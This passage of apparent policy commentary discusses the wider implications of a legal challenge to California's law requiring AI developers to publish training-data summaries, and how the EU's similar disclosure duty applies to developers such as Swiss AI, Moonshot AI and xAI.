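CAIDP says the California case has "national and potentially global" implications, and expects a win for the state to encourage other jurisdictions and a broad loss to discourage them. It is plausible that a win would encourage them, but a loss should discourage foreign legislators much less than American ones, because most other countries have no equivalent of strict scrutiny for compelled disclosures. Foreign legislators would learn more from evidence about whether anyone uses the summaries, which Bernal's court may eventually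 hear.

The European duty to publish a summary also applies to developers in other countries, since it depends on where a company offers a model. Swiss AI has posted a summary for its Apertus model. Maynard couldn't find one for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but Moonshot has to publish one only if it has put the model on the EU market. Even if xAI defeated California's law, it would still have to publish summaries for the models it offers in the EU, and Californians could read those.
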